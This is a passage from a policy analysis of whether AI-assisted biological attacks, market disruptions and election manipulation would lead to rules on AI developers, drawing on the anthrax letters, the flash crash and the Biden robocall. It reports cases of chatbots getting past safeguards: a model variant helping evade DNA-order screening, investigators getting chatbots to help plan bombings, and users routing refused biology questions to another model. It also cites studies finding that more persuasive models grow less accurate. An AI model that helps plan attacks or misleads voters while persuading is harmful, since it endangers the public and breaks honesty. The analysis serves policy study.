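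The developer is more exposed here because its safeguards have plainly failed. Victims may sue it even when there is an obvious human culprit, as two plaintiffs have done with OpenAI. KNST's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) describes a Charlotte man's claim that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for the plot. The widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting makes a similar argument. Neither suit has established that OpenAI was at fault.

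Evidence that the developer had been warned would do further damage, as ignored test results did in the bank-hacking experiments. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show what such evidence could look like. With the outer layer of filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Versions with the full set of safeguards always refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every request, and did so before releasing the model on 17 November. If OpenAI had shipped the weaker variant and someone planning an attack had then got past the outer filters, senators would have asked for the test report as evidence that the company had been warned.

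The developer's awkward but effective defence would be that the attack failed. It could argue that the model had not given the attacker much help, since he could not produce a working weapon, and that he could have found the same information in a library.

### An outbreak of unknown origin

Suppose a new virus kills hundreds of thousands of people and nobody claims responsibility. To link it to an AI developer, investigators would have to establish that somebody made or altered the virus, find out who, show that this person used AI, and identify the model. If each step had a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed about 6% of the time.

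COVID-19 suggests that investigators may be unable to establish even whether a pandemic began in a laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, yet its origin is still unsettled. In June 2025 a WHO expert group said that the available evidence suggested a natural jump from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared the information it needed. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. If investigators cannot settle whether a virus came from a laboratory after years of work, they have little hope of finding out whether someone there used a chatbot.

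An attacker could also choose a disease that already occurs naturally. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be difficult to tell from an ordinary outbreak. The developer's records might help tell the difference, but only if the developer had kept them and knew which of its many biology conversations to check. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's cases reached Claude through services that stored no conversations, and one service used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. If the attacker had used a downloadable model, no developer would have records.

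Without proof, people would blame whoever they already distrusted. Many Americans blamed China for COVID-19, and a foreign government would again be easier to blame than a software company.

The invented figures below compare the three events, assuming in each case that the event has happened and that a proposal is ready.

| Step (all numbers invented) | Plot stopped by the developer | Failed release | Outbreak of unknown origin |
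|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part becomes known | 90% | 70% | 5% |
| Blame reaches the developer | 5% | 50% | 70% |
| A binding rule passes | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| All three | 0.9% | 10.5% | 2.8% |

The outbreak would cause by far the most alarm, but it is less likely than the failed release to lead to a rule on developers because the chance of discovering AI's part in it is low. The two would be equally likely to do so only if that chance were about 19%.

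### What followed the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong scientist before settling on Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

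Congress acted before investigators had identified the attacker. That October it barred several categories of people, including convicted felons, from possessing select agents, the government's term for certain dangerous germs and toxins. A second law, signed in June 2002, required laboratories to register their select agents and put staff through federal background checks. Before these laws, the government had regulated only transfers of select agents between laboratories, under a 1996 anti-terrorism law passed after the Oklahoma City bombing. After the FBI named Ivins, the government added stricter rules on who could work with the most dangerous select agents.

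All of these duties fell on laboratories and their staff, which made sense because the anthrax in the letters must have come from a laboratory. A patient's blood would not show that an attacker had used a chatbot, so an AI company could escape attention in a way that laboratories could not.

Prosecutors still use these laws against individuals. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reports that a grand jury indicted a 34-year-old from East Cleveland on two charges, one of which was possession of a toxin by a restricted person, an offence Congress created in October 2001. Prosecution under existing law is the routine response when police catch someone with a poison, and it requires no new rules.

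### Gene-synthesis companies, laboratories or developers

After an attack with a synthetic virus, companies that make DNA to order would be the first candidates for new rules. An attacker without access to a dangerous virus might need their products, and the companies can check both orders and customers' identities. Many already do this voluntarily, but buyers can go to a company that doesn't.

The Biden administration announced in 2024 that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders from all customers. Harvard's Belfer Center also wants screening to cover private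 orders, and proposes requiring a federal licence to buy sensitive laboratory equipment.

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, in a draft Biotech Act that needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Britain has voluntary screening guidance.

Screening has most of the features that helped earlier rules on manufacturers pass quickly. Only suppliers can do it, legislators have a bill, and firms that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to pay for it too. The rule would work whether or not the attacker had used AI, so nobody would need to settle that question first.

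Attention would turn next to laboratories, particularly if the agent had been stolen from one. Federal agencies already regulate laboratories and could tighten the rules without a new statute, but this would do little to stop someone working in a garage.

Developers are the hardest of the three to reach, but the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives legislators a reason to include them. Its experts estimated that if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza, the yearly risk of a large epidemic would be 1.25%. They estimated that this would fall to 0.4% if governments required DNA screening and developers kept their models closed and hard to trick. The published figures cover these measures together, so they don't show how much screening would achieve alone.

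### Whether the rules would reach developers

The frontier laws make it harder for developers to say that an attack was not their responsibility. California and New York treat expert-level help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to assess the same danger. Anthropic's proposal for legislation lists biological weapons first among the risks. No attack was needed to prompt these measures. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical paper, links policymakers' attention to a flurry of media reports that often featured company and think-tank leaders.

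After an attack, legislators would therefore not have to argue that AI law should cover biological attacks. California's attorney general could start by asking whether the developer had followed its published safety framework. Legislators would most likely amend existing law, because the current definitions set a high bar. A failed release that put six people in hospital would fall far short of the fifty deaths or serious injuries in New York's definition, so legislators could lower the threshold or make near-misses reportable.

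A safeguard failure is also easy to understand, and voters can be appalled by one without knowing how a model works. Meyer (2026), *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. But this was a test, and two weeks later Congress had still passed no legislation in response.

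The planner of a biological attack would take most of the blame, as Henry Brown did for ordering the bank hack, which is a strong reason to doubt that a plot would lead to general rules on developers. But the Tylenol poisonings led regulators to impose a duty on drug makers, even though hardly anyone blamed them, and developers of biology-capable models could similarly have to verify who their users are.

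People also want AI for medicine. An essay on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website predicts that AI companies might respond to an AI-assisted bioweapon by demanding to move faster, to build better defences against pandemics. A frightened public waiting for a vaccine would take this argument seriously. As with cyber defence, it is much weaker against controls on access than against a ban, and developers have begun to adopt such controls voluntarily. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a life sciences model that the company offers only to users it trusts. A law requiring every developer to do the same would change little for these two and mainly affect their competitors.

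Finally, a foiled plot may persuade people that the safeguards work. Anthropic's cases partly support this, since its filters blocked the chikungunya request and limited a bird flu researcher to its weakest models. But Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The filters also did little to hinder two projects on toxins, because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons.

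If police stopped a planned biological attack, the public's reaction would probably depend on how they found the plotter. If the AI developer had reported him, people would credit its safeguards. If a neighbour had complained about a smell, and police then found on his laptop that a chatbot had helped him for four months, people would see the arrest as a reason to regulate the developer.

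## A financial market disruption

Investigators would have much better records after a market disruption than after an outbreak of unknown origin, when they might never learn that the attacker had used a chatbot. Exchanges and brokers log every order and who placed it. But these logs identify the firm that traded, and regulators have usually not looked beyond that firm.

### Trading systems, false news and attacks on banks

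Markets stay calm partly because investors disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 funds has a 5% chance of selling $1 billion of shares each day. If the funds decide independently, about five sell on a typical day, and 20 or more sell on about one day in ten million. If they all follow the same model, none sells on 19 days out of 20, and on the other day they sell $100 billion at once. That crashes the market, even though average daily sales are the same as when the funds decide independently.

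Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has added that such agents might collude, or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank is also running simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) notes that such disruption could happen even if every system did what its owner intended. In that case, there might be no defect to blame on a developer.

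A simpler danger is that someone posts a convincing AI-generated picture or recording of a disaster that never happened, and trading programs that read the news sell before a person has checked it.

The third danger is an attack on a bank, or on software that many banks share. AI could also disrupt banks without any attacker. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey expects models to find so many software flaws that banks and suppliers will have to install fixes much faster, which raises the risk of mistakes and outages. A rushed update that froze payments for two days would resemble the CrowdStrike failure, and customers would blame the bank or its software supplier long before they blamed the model that found the flaw.

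### How likely the authorities think it is

None of the main financial authorities gives a probability for such a disruption. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system for the G20, worries most about cyberattacks. Bailey, who also chairs the board, warned G20 ministers in a letter published in August (FSB, 2026) that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his concern that this could undermine confidence across the financial system, because so many firms depend on a few suppliers.

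The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 calls cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It cites recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are hard to control.

The Bank is less worried about trading agents because it thinks their use in the most important financial functions is still limited. In an October survey of British financial firms, 80% of those that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, Business Quarter reports. These percentages don't account for firm size, though, and one very large fund could matter more than fifty small ones.

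The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, published before AI agents were in wide use, similarly predicted that AI would make markets more efficient but also faster and harder to monitor. It suggested that exchanges might need new ways to stop sudden crashes.

A short, contained disturbance seems very likely within a few years, since markets have had several without modern AI. A banking crisis caused mainly by AI is much less likely. The Bank and the FSB also worry about a fall in the share prices of AI companies, which may be the most likely kind of "AI crash". But an AI system would not have caused that fall, and the new rules would probably concern lending and debt.

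### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. According to the regulators' joint report, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

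An automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange ended the fall in futures, but some shares in large companies still sold for a penny. In 2015 the police arrested Navinder Sarao, who had traded from his parents' house in west London and placed large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, though how much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a software error. It had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an old function, which the new system accidentally switched on. That function kept sending orders after it had filled customers' requests, and Knight made more than four million trades in those 45 minutes. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody had acted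 on them. Within days, Knight needed a rescue by outside investors.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted three sets of rules in these years.

| Rule | Adopted | What it requires | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts for individual shares | June 2010, replaced by price limits approved in 2012 | A pause when a price moves too far too fast | Exchanges and brokers |
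| Market access rule | November 2010 | Automatic checks that block mistaken or excessive orders | Brokers with direct access to exchanges |
| Regulation SCI | November 2014 | Tested systems, backups and reports of failures | Exchanges, clearing houses and larger trading venues |

The SEC approved the first of the new trading halts five weeks after the flash crash, about as long as the FDA took to respond to the Tylenol poisonings. It already had the power to approve them, and the exchanges wanted them. The SEC had proposed the market access rule in January 2010, four months before the crash, so this was another case where regulators already had a proposal ready. The rule was in force by the time of Knight's accident, and the SEC used it to fine the company $12 million. Regulation SCI, which drew partly on Knight's failure, doesn't cover ordinary brokers like Knight. The SEC proposed extending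 it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

None of these rules applied to a company just because it wrote trading software. Knight had written its own, but it had to comply because it was a broker. The SEC came closest in 2016, when it approved a requirement that people who design trading algorithms at brokerage firms pass an exam and register, but this left out independent software companies.

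In 2018 the Justice Department did charge one software developer, Jitesh Thakkar, with helping Sarao to manipulate the market. Thakkar's small company had built a custom trading program for Sarao. At the trial in 2019 the judge threw out the conspiracy charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and prosecutors dropped the case. If it is this hard to convict someone who built a tool to one trader's specification, prosecutors are unlikely to convict the developer of a general-purpose model on the same argument.

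### A false explosion at the Pentagon

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture that appeared to show smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It was probably AI-generated. Several accounts with paid verification badges shared it, including one posing as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said there was no explosion.

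The market reaction was small, and nobody publicly established which image generator had made the picture. Most of the criticism went to the accounts, and to Twitter for selling the badges. No binding rule on developers followed. Two months later, seven AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would develop ways to mark AI-made content, but they were responding to a much wider worry about fakes.

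This kind of shock can happen without AI. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 briefly fell by about 1%, three times as far as it did after the Pentagon picture. A legislator who wanted to prevent another such shock would have as much reason to look at social networks, or at programs that trade on unchecked headlines, as at image generators.

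### Why finance keeps its disasters

Every firm that trades on an exchange or takes deposits needs a licence, and must answer for its tools as a condition of that licence. Under the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, a firm stays fully responsible even for software it buys from another company. A fund that lost billions by following a chatbot could sue the chatbot's developer, but its regulator would still hold the fund responsible.

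Trading records also make it easier to identify the firm than the AI model it used. American regulators needed almost five months to explain the flash crash, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders. It identifies the broker and customer behind an order but not the AI model that suggested it. After a crash caused by similar models, officials would know within days who had sold, but would have to ask each firm what software it had used.

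Financial regulators can also act without a new law, but they act on the firms they supervise. Mythos alarmed them in April 2026, and in May Britain's Treasury, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement on what banks and insurers should do. It advised firms to consider AI-enabled defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks (FCA). Bailey told Parliament that the Bank might go further and expect some firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, or to have a backup facility that provides a minimum service. The FSB did ask governments to support "safe and responsible model release", which concerns developers, but it can only advise.

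Credit rating agencies are a partial exception. Banks and investors around the world had relied on a few agencies to judge mortgage investments, and many of the top-rated investments failed in the 2007–2009 crisis. The United States and the EU then tightened regulation of the agencies, even though they had only supplied opinions. But this happened only after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, in which an error by the same few suppliers had spread through the whole system.

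### Supervising the suppliers that banks share

EU regulators can now oversee a shared supplier before a crisis like that happens. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial authorities designate technology companies as critical. The criteria include how much damage the supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are and how many of them depend on it (Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025)). The authorities can then demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. They can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate, and as a last resort national regulators can make banks stop using it.

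The authorities drew up the first list from registers of banks' contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Google also trains frontier models, but the authorities chose it as a cloud provider.

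This may change. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)).

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". In July 2026 the Treasury designated the first four, all cloud and technology units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (*UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026)). In January a parliamentary committee had asked it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). From 2027, British financial firms must also tell regulators more about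 their suppliers (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*). This information should show how many firms depend on the same developer.

An outage is the event most likely to put a developer on these lists. If one company's model failed and 40 banks could not answer customers or check payments for fraud, officials would already have the power and criteria to list the company, and evidence that banks depended on it. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic showed how suddenly customers can lose access to a supplier. The European Central Bank has since advised financial firms to map their reliance on AI suppliers and arrange alternatives (Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*).

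Designation would put binding duties on a frontier developer, but only because banks rely on it. The British regime covers only the services a supplier provides to the financial sector. Neither regime would have covered the unreleased research model that broke into Hugging Face. Risk managers also question how much control European regulators will have over American companies, even those with subsidiaries in the EU (Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

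In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act lets bank regulators examine some of the companies that provide services to banks. Congress passed it in 1962 with bookkeeping and cheque processing in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers model developers.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

Finance could also provide a model for an AI regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and can expel them. The industry pays for it and the SEC oversees it. It grew out of a 1938 law that was part of the long response to the 1929 crash.

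A Lawfare article describes how quickly the idea spread to AI. Its author proposed a FINRA for frontier models in April 2026, Google adopted the structure in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body to be running before the end of the year. Under his plan, independent experts would review models and work with government laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Kahn and Forlini report that membership would be voluntary at first and become mandatory once the tests had proved reliable.

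Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version for the White House. The SEC would oversee it, since no other federal agency has explicit power to delegate to self-regulatory bodies and supervise them (Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026)). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

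The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a private body able to block a model's release would hold government power, and that the Constitution limits Congress's ability to give such power to private parties. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled on similar grounds that FINRA could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI version of FINRA could survive the objection if a government agency had the final say, though that would make it slower and less independent of politics.

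A financial disruption might revive the plan, because the Treasury and the SEC would be leading the response and already have a draft. The plan would be a fairly good response to an AI-assisted attack on a bank, since the body would test how well models can hack. It would do much less about trading systems that react alike, because testing one model at a time can show that it gives sensible advice without revealing that 100 funds would follow the same advice at the same time.

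## Why election manipulation led to rules on content and not on models

AI-assisted election manipulation has already happened several times. Most American states now have laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. These laws mainly restrict the people who make and distribute the fakes, and do not regulate how AI models are developed. Election law holds campaigns responsible for the software they use, much as financial regulators do with trading firms.

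### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls.

The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, describes how the calls were made. Kramer wrote the script and had his father pay a street magician $150 to produce the recording. The magician used voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. A calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, then placed 9,581 calls using equipment from its sister company, Life Corporation, and Lingo Telecom carried some of them onto the telephone network. At Kramer's request, the calls displayed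 the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden and did not know the number was being used.

| Party | Role | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Planned the calls and wrote the script | $6 million FCC fine; criminal trial and acquittal; lost a civil suit |
| Street magician | Made the recording | No fine from the FCC; not a defendant in the civil suit |
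| ElevenLabs | Made the voice-cloning software | No fine from the FCC; not a defendant in the civil suit |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation | Placed the calls | Settled the civil suit |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried calls onto the network | Paid $1 million to settle with the FCC; settled the civil suit |

The FCC fined Kramer $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The fine was for falsifying caller ID, a violation that does not depend on what the caller says, so Kramer could have received the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo's settlement required it to check its customers more carefully.

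New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer never appeared in the civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters, and the judge barred him from organising similar calls nationwide.

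Within a week of the calls, the voice-fraud detection company Pindrop had identified ElevenLabs' software as the source, and ElevenLabs had suspended the account, according to Fortune (2024). In the cyberattacks and outbreaks considered earlier, developers might escape blame because nobody could tell whose model the attacker had used. In this case investigators knew whose software had been used, but they still pursued the consultant and the telephone companies.

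On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law that restricts automated calls. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that calls using these voices remained legal under the same limits as other recorded calls, which generally include getting the recipient's consent, although many headlines announced that they were now illegal. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the FCC had begun an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, two months before Kramer's calls. His calls probably sped up a decision that was already on its way, and that decision applied to callers.

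Kramer testified that he had wanted to give a wake-up call about the dangers of unregulated AI. If that is true, he staged a warning shot, and it partly succeeded. The FCC later proposed requiring political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, but according to Ramer, the agency showed signs of loosening its rules after Donald Trump won the presidency.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Intelligence documents that the president declassified on 4 December described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and influencers paid to promote him. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, although Romanians abroad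 had already begun voting in the second round.

The court found that the campaign had involved non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, as well as money from undeclared sources. But it named no model or AI company, and the documents were mostly about accounts and payments. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December over how it recommended content and handled political advertising. Romania tightened its labelling rules for online political advertising before the new election in May 2025. Prosecutors investigated Georgescu's finances.

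Investigators could therefore ask two familiar questions, who had paid for the campaign and whether the platform had followed its own rules, without having to establish whether an AI model had written the posts. Even Russia's role, which many politicians assumed, remained disputed, and Romanian journalists reported that a governing party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

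### What the state laws require

Five American states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, and 31 had them by July 2026, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. The robocall was one reason for the increase, and California's legislature cited it when it passed its law. But the sudden popularity of image and voice generators would probably have led to some of these laws anyway.

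Four states (Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas) ban deceptive political deepfakes even if they carry a disclaimer. The other 27 states with laws on political deepfakes generally require a disclaimer. Most of the laws with a time limit apply only in the 90 days before an election, and Texas's applies only in the last 30. News organisations, online platforms and obvious satire are typically exempt. Colorado comes closest to involving the AI's maker, because the file's metadata must identify the tool that created the deepfake, but that duty falls on whoever publishes the deepfake and not on the toolmaker.

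Several of these laws have failed in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's AB 2839, which let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue over it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) accepts that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in acting. But the First Amendment requires a state that restricts political speech to use the least restrictive means available. The judge thought California could have relied on fact-checking, public education and existing laws such as defamation instead. He also objected that the law punished fakes that might harm a candidate while allowing fakes that helped one.

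The same judge struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label deepfakes. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) relies on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Hawaii's law on election deepfakes required a disclaimer to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters as large as the largest text. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down after a challenge by the satirical website the Babylon Bee. She found that the law was too vague and that it punished a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of harm (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports a similar ruling in September 2026 in favour of a political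 action committee accused of breaking a new state law. In Minnesota, the social network X is challenging the state's deepfake ban. The attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that X has not shown that it faces a credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

### The 2026 midterms

AI-made political ads became common in the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 such ads by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them, and called this an undercount. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) reports that the project's total had reached 220 ads and $137 million by 11 October.

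Many of the ads showed opponents saying or doing things they had not said or done. In Texas, the Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, a Republican, used AI to show his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with crayon. In Georgia, a group allied with Senate Republicans ran fake videos of Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. The ads did not disclose the use of AI, and Georgia law did not require it. Ossoff demanded that the group take the ad down. Like the other candidates Solender quotes, he complained about the people who had made the ad.

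Frontier developers were more involved than in 2024. The Brennan Center, a voting rights think tank, tested popular chatbots between February and August. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, including their own. Follow-up tests in October found that they would still create fake election images. That month, OpenAI also announced that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. On election day, Newton (2026) reported in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that the developers had set up election "war rooms".

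None of this has led to a federal law on AI in political advertising. A week before the war rooms story, Newton had called the midterms "the AI election that wasn't", because voters were focused on other issues.

### Four explanations

Perhaps legislatures regulated the sharing of election deepfakes because a fake video hurts a candidate only when somebody shows it to voters. This explanation fits the state election laws but not the response to sexual deepfakes, which are also content. After the Grok scandal, governments acted against xAI itself. Minnesota punishes people who spread election deepfakes, but it has a separate law that lets it fine companies whose tools create fake nude images of real people. A judge allowed the state to enforce that law while xAI challenged it, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). An appeals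 court then temporarily blocked it, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports.

Frontier developers may also have avoided new rules because the manipulators used cheap tools. Kramer needed $150 and a voice-cloning website, and Georgescu's supporters needed accounts and money. A testing requirement for the most capable models would not have stopped either of them. That is a good reason not to respond to a robocall with a law on frontier models, but it does not explain why hardly anyone proposed a rule for voice-cloning companies. The reason is also becoming weaker now that people can make election fakes with the leading chatbots.

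The difficulty of showing that deepfakes change votes probably had less influence on whom the laws targeted. Kramer denied that his calls had reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden had won easily, according to Fortune (2024). In 2026 most AI advertising favored Republicans and Democrats still won control of Congress, but the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Still, 31 states passed laws without proof that a deepfake had changed a result, and Romania annulled an election. Weak evidence of harm hurt these laws later, when judges asked what they would prevent, but it didn't stop legislatures from passing them or lead legislatures to regulate speakers instead of toolmakers.

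The main reason is that officials had ready targets other than model developers. The FCC had a caller ID law, a robocall law and an inquiry already under way. Romania had campaign finance rules, and the European Commission had power over TikTok. State legislatures could have regulated anyone, but they already required campaigns to say who had paid for an advertisement, and a disclaimer about AI is a small addition. Campaign advertising also has a known sponsor, unlike the content made by Grok's anonymous users, so when a super PAC puts its name on a fake video, its opponents already know whom to blame.

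The companies that regulators can most easily act against aren't always the ones the public blames most. Verasight found that only 12% of Americans ranked the platform as most responsible for harmful AI political content, but the Commission investigated TikTok because it had the power to do so.

### When the chatbot does the persuading

In all of these cases, a person used AI to produce a message. A chatbot that argued with millions of voters one at a time would be different, because the model would write each message during the conversation, and no two voters would see the same one.

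*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such conversations work by having voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. In the American experiment, with 2,306 people before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the average effect of video advertisements in the two previous presidential elections. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. They mostly argued politely from facts and evidence, and persuaded people less when the researchers stopped them from doing so. Some of their claims were inaccurate, and chatbots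 supporting right-wing candidates made more of these.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. Adapting the argument to personal information about the user made little difference. A model optimised in every way shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they were initially opposed. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

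| Experiment | People | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris; 1.5 towards Trump |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | About 3,600 | About 10 points among opposition voters |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, Britain | 76,977 | 15.9 points with a fully optimised model |

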